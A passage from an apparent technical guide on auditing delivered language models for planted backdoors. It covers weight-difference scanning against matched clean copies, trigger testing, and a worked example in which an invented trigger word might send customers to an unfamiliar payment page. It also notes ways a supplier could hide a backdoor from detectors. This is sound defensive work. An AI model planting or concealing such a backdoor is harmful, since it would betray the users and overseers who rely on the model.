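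An auditor can check some of the supplier's declarations exactly. If the supplier says that training did not change the token embeddings, they must be identical to the parent model's. If the supplier says it merged a rank-16 adapter, the update to each matrix must have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding in the storage format. A mismatch shows that the declaration is wrong, but it doesn't prove an attack.

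For the rest of the change, the auditor should use at least two kinds of method. The best weight-based method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. They also found some ways to hide a backdoor from weight-based methods and others to hide it from activation- and output-based methods, but none of these worked against both groups.

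Using more methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. Two independent methods with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would flag almost 10% of clean models between them. The auditor should run both on the same clean copies and choose thresholds that keep the combined rate acceptable.

### Follow a flag with behavioural tests

A statistical flag shows only that a model is unusual, so the auditor still has to test whether the unusual part does any harm.

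Bulut's output comparison is a low-compute first test that doesn't require the trigger. It feeds the base model and the fine-tune six sample tasks with correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely. The reviewing language model flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models from this list and 40 from the weight summary, but the difference was not statistically significant.

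The auditor should then insert any suspicious words into ordinary prompts and compare the suspect model with the clean copies, both at full precision and in the deployed form. If a trigger works 95% of the time, the chance that it fails on three independent prompts in a row is about 1 in 8,000. A few prompts are therefore enough to test the right trigger, but adding more won't help if the auditor has the wrong trigger.

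The auditor also has to check that the detector still works after the transformation. One way is to plant a harmless test backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model rename a variable, in a clean copy, then transform and scan that copy. If the scan misses the test backdoor, its failure to flag the suspect model is little evidence that the model is clean. This check would have exposed the failure of Neural Cleanse at 8 bits.

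It is reasonable to clear a flagged model if all of the following hold:

- Exact repetition accounts for every deterministic step, or the auditor carried out those steps with trusted software.
- The remaining change scores within the range of the matched clean copies, or the auditor has traced the excess to a declared purpose and reproduced it in a harmless copy.
- The behavioural tests found no unwanted behaviour that is absent from the clean copies, at full precision or in the deployed form.
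- The same scans detected the test backdoor.

If the auditor finds no harmful behaviour but can't explain the anomaly, the verdict should be "unresolved". Even a cleared model could contain a backdoor the tests can't detect. In Bulut's experiment, the reviewing language model found none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends approving a quantized model only for the software, hardware and tasks on which a team has tested it, and the same limit makes sense for a security audit.

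### A worked audit

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a public language model on a company's support documents and delivers a 4-bit copy. The auditor's scanner scores each token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, relative to clean full-precision fine-tunes. It flags any model with a score above 10, and the delivered copy scores 61. (All scores in this example are invented.)

Let W₀ be the base model, W₁ the supplier's full-precision fine-tune, D the delivered model and Q the declared quantization. The weight difference then has three parts:

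D − W₀ = [D − Q(W₁)] + [Q(W₁) − W₁] + [W₁ − W₀].

From left to right, these are any edit that the declared quantization doesn't explain, the rounding error, and the effect of training.

The auditor obtains W₁ and the quantization settings and repeats the quantization. Every matrix's hash matches the one in D, so D − Q(W₁) is zero. By the earlier estimates, 4-bit rounding moves the weights by about 12%. If the training moved them by 1%, rounding accounts for more than 99% of the squared difference. The auditor then quantizes the untouched base model with the same settings, and it scores 60, so rounding alone is enough to cause the flag.

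The auditor still needs to check the training, because rounding error could hide a real anomaly. At full precision, the supplier's fine-tune scores 13.6. The auditor trains 19 clean copies on screened documents with the declared settings, and their highest scores range from 5.8 to 9.1. The copies' updates are about as large as the supplier's, which fits the declared learning rate and number of steps, so the declared training settings don't explain the supplier's higher score.

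Two tokens in the supplier's fine-tune exceed the clean range. "Beacon", the company's product name, scores 12.4 and "walnut" scores 13.6. The auditor trains three more copies on the supplier's own documents. In these copies, "Beacon" scores about as high as in the supplier's model, but "walnut" never scores above 3.

| Model scanned | Highest score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered 4-bit copy | 61 | The original flag |
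| Base model, quantized the same way | 60 | Rounding alone causes a flag |
| Supplier's fine-tune at full precision | 13.6 ("walnut") | Rounding was not the only anomaly |
| 19 clean copies, screened documents | 5.8–9.1 | The training settings don't explain the score |
| 3 copies, supplier's documents | 11.8–12.9 ("Beacon") | The documents explain "Beacon" but not "walnut" |

The word "walnut" is the one finding that harmless transformations don't explain. To test it, the auditor inserts the word into 300 support questions and gives them to the supplier's fine-tune, the 4-bit copy and several clean copies. If the word makes only the supplier's models send customers to an unfamiliar payment page, the auditor has found a backdoor.

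If nothing changes, "walnut" may still be part of a longer trigger, because methods like Khilar's identify only one token of a phrase. The auditor should test phrases that contain the word and ask the supplier what else went into the training. If the supplier forgot to list, say, a batch of documents from a nut importer, the auditor could read those documents and add them to the training data of another copy. If "walnut" scores as high in that copy and the documents are harmless, ordinary training explains the remainder.

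If the supplier has no explanation, the company can use one of the 19 clean copies instead, as long as that copy performs well enough. This is safer than trying to repair the suspect model, since Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a known trojan an unsolved problem.

### Costs and objections

Training 19 clean copies takes about 19 times as much compute as the original fine-tuning, so if that took an afternoon on one graphics card, the copies will take 19 afternoons. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large developer's post-training even once. Quantized and pruned controls take much less compute because they usually need no training. A company can also reuse its clean copies for later deliveries as long as the base model and the supplier's settings stay the same.

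Auditors of public models often lack the files they need. Liu and Tsai found that 111 of 198 popular repositories offered both a full-precision file and any calibration data used in quantization. The number rises to 148 if weights in the declared base model's repository also count, but for a fine-tuned model those weights may predate the fine-tuning. Without the full-precision weights that were quantized, an auditor can still run trigger searches and behavioural tests but can't separate the effects of rounding from those of training.

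A supplier may also misstate the settings, by mistake or on purpose. For example, if a supplier passed off one of Lelle's poisoned rank-16 adapters as rank 32, the auditor would set the threshold too high to catch it. The auditor can easily check the rank in the adapter file. The learning rate and number of steps are harder to verify, but they affect the size of the update, so the auditor should investigate an update much smaller than those of the clean copies as carefully as one that is much larger.

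If auditors accept small differences when an exact match fails, an attacker can hide edits within that tolerance, as with semi-fragile watermarks. Auditors can reduce this risk by narrowing the list of possible builds, or avoid it by quantizing the parent model themselves.

Distilled models are the hardest case. If the student started from a public base model, the auditor can treat the student as a fine-tune of that model. If it started from random weights, there are no parent weights to subtract. The auditor can use a clean process to distil other students from the same teacher, then compare their outputs and trigger-search results with the suspect's. But those students may inherit a backdoor from the teacher, so the auditor has to examine the teacher separately.

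### Existing guidance

Recent guidance covers parts of this procedure. Reese and colleagues recommend testing by a dedicated team or certification body before critical use, provenance checks, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring. Pandey and Ye advise on when to scan. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends comparing a quantized model with its exact original on each type of task, and Liu and Tsai propose a signed record that lets others repeat a quantization.

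None of these recommendations requires an auditor to scan clean models that have undergone the same transformation as the suspect model. They are not formal standards, so one can't tell from them whether a standards body such as NIST or ISO requires such controls.
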